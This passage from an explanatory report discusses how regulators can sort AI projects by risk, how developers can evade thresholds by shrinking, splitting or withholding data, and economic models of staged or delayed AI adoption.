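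Among the 559 start-ups that the researchers could classify, 25% had at least one high-risk use. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers classified each start-up by its riskiest use and ignored the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and both choices raise the study's share.

The language models' answers matched the final human decision for 89.6% of the start-ups. The models flagged 197 as high-risk, including all 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk and 55 others. These results may overstate the software's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its answers before making their own decisions. The share of flags that were correct, 72%, would also be lower if high-risk start-ups were rarer. With the same error rates and only 10 high-risk start-ups in 1,000, the software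 would flag all 10 and about 131 others, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar problem with other software, which classified generated descriptions of AI systems by risk. The software found 88% of the high-risk cases, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It separated limited-risk systems from minimal-risk ones less reliably, because the EU AI Act does not define that boundary clearly.

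People who work with AI also struggle. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner gave a web-based questionnaire to 78 employees of a large industrial company who wanted to classify AI systems. In the main phase, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other European product laws required an outside safety assessment. In an earlier phase with observers present, some participants misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse instead of the system's intended purpose. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire on their own. The study did not measure how many final classifications were correct, so the error rate is unknown.

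Better instructions should make projects easier to classify. The employees used the questionnaire before the Commission explained its definition of an AI system in February 2025, and the German study was finished before the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) calls the draft the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules. But guidelines can't make up for missing facts about a project. For example, software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can become high-risk if the employer starts using workers' personal characteristics.

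### Developers who work around the rules

These errors are honest, but a developer that wants to avoid strict rules can also make a project look safer or smaller than it is. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to fall below the limit. The US government took a year to change the rule. Nvidia broke no law, and a developer that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could just as legally cut it by a tenth to stay under a limit of 10^25.

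Shrinking a model to stay below a regulatory threshold does little harm if the smaller model is correspondingly less dangerous. But it wastes effort, and developers have more reason to do it when all the duties start at one threshold. Many developers will stay just below a single threshold that costs €5 million to cross, but few will redesign a model to avoid one of five thresholds that each add €1 million.

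Developers can also stay below a threshold by splitting a project. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because its size thresholds for environmental assessments ignored the combined effect of smaller projects, such as neighbouring peat workings. Developers could therefore avoid assessment by dividing up the work. An AI developer might similarly train a model in one subsidiary and extend it in another. The usual remedy is to add the pieces together, as California's SB 53 does when it counts later modifications towards a model's training compute.

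Developers can also withhold unfavourable data. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a sceptical buyer can often overcome this problem, and the same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose four developers know that their projects have a 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of causing a disaster. If the regulator assumes the average, 2.5%, for any developer that stays silent, the two safest will publish their results. The average for the silent ones is then 3.5%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. Only the developer at 4% stays silent, so the regulator can infer that its project is the most dangerous.

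This works only if the regulator can check the data and knows that the developer has them. A developer could escape by never running the test, so the regulator has to specify which tests are compulsory. Companies may also have an innocent reason for silence. Anthropic, for example, said it made its redactions to METR's report out of concern about helping competitors. Letting inspectors see the data confidentially would remove that reason.

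### What to do when sorting fails

If a regulator cannot tell in advance which projects are dangerous, it can review them in stages. A developer might start with 1,000 users, then expand to 100,000 and finally to everyone, reporting problems before each expansion. Suppose a medical chatbot seriously harms one user in 50,000. A trial with 1,000 users has a 2% chance of revealing the problem, while one with 100,000 has an 86% chance. The larger trial would harm two people on average, while releasing the chatbot to ten million people at once would harm 200. Staged review works well when harm grows with the number of users and someone notices it quickly, but it doesn't work for a biological tool that anyone can copy on the first day.

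A regulator can also make rules for companies instead of projects. It might require a company to have a safety team, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems, whatever the company is building. IFP recommends laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers for companies that automate AI research, which may have no separate product to inspect. Companies gain less from splitting projects under such rules, if the rules cover subsidiaries. But the rules also apply the same requirements to a company's harmless work as to its dangerous work, and rules written for large companies may not cover a university laboratory or a new start-up.

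**Uniform rules** don't require regulators to sort projects, and whether they are sensible depends on their cost. Han found that blanket penalties lead to overregulation, which is a good argument against putting every project through a €300,000 procedure but a much weaker one against asking every developer to register a project and report accidents. If registration and reporting cost €3,000 per project and prevented a tenth of the harm, they would be worthwhile even for the 892 projects cleared in the earlier example, provided a dangerous one would cause more than about €27 million of harm.

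Liability, which makes developers pay for the damage they cause, is a uniform rule that applies after harm occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Joshua Gans (2024) compares regulation before and after harm occurs and finds that the best approach depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the technology's benefits. Liability does not require the regulator to predict which project will fail, but it depends on developers being able to pay.

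### Slower adoption while people learn about the harms

A government could instead slow the spread of AI until people know more about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice for an economy with many sectors, such as education, banking and health care. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

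Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In the paper's main example, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the loss is

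Q_O/(r − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(r − g_N).

Q_O and Q_N are yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and r is the rate at which society discounts future income. δ is the damage, expressed as a multiple of the new technology's output. The first part is the value of the old technology's future output, which the sector gives up, and the second is the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

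In the example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. With a discount rate of 4% and the old technology growing by 2% a year, the formula gives these dates.

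| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector should adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors should have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors should have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster progress brings the first adoption forward but delays the last by 16 years. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if a disaster destroys more than the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

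The dates also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so a sector loses nothing by waiting in the first year and very little in the next few. A technology that started out much more productive would justify earlier adoption.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Taxing AI at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely while the others wait until a fixed date, and prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation. The government still has to rank sectors by danger, but only roughly, and it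 does not need a risk estimate for every project.

The main objection to the model is that it assumes people learn about the danger at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, so a government that delays adoption also delays the evidence it is waiting for.

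Gans's model has two periods. In this example, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and causes damage of 4 if it is harmful, and effects in the second period count for 10% less than effects in the first. If half of the economy adopts harmful AI in the first period, there is a 50% chance of discovering the harm before the second. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, based on the manuscript's formulas with their algebraic errors corrected.

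| Probability that AI is harmful | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 20% | All | 69% |
| 30% | All | None |
| 40% | None | None |

If the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. If it is harmless, which has a 70% chance, the economy can use it safely in the second period, for an average gain of 0.63. Adoption is therefore worthwhile, unless the economy would be unable to stop using a harmful technology.

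Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later work. So the disagreement is mainly about which assumption fits a given harm. Bias in hiring software may appear only when real employers use it, and they can stop using it, so a limited early release makes sense. Delay makes more sense for a biological tool, because researchers can test it in a secure laboratory, and releasing it to learn whether it is dangerous could cause a pandemic.

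A government that chooses delay has to act early, because people can adopt a technology quickly and it is hard to withdraw once they rely on it. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users two months after its launch. The government also has to make sure that laboratories test the technology during the delay. Otherwise it will know no more about the danger when the delay ends than it did at the start.
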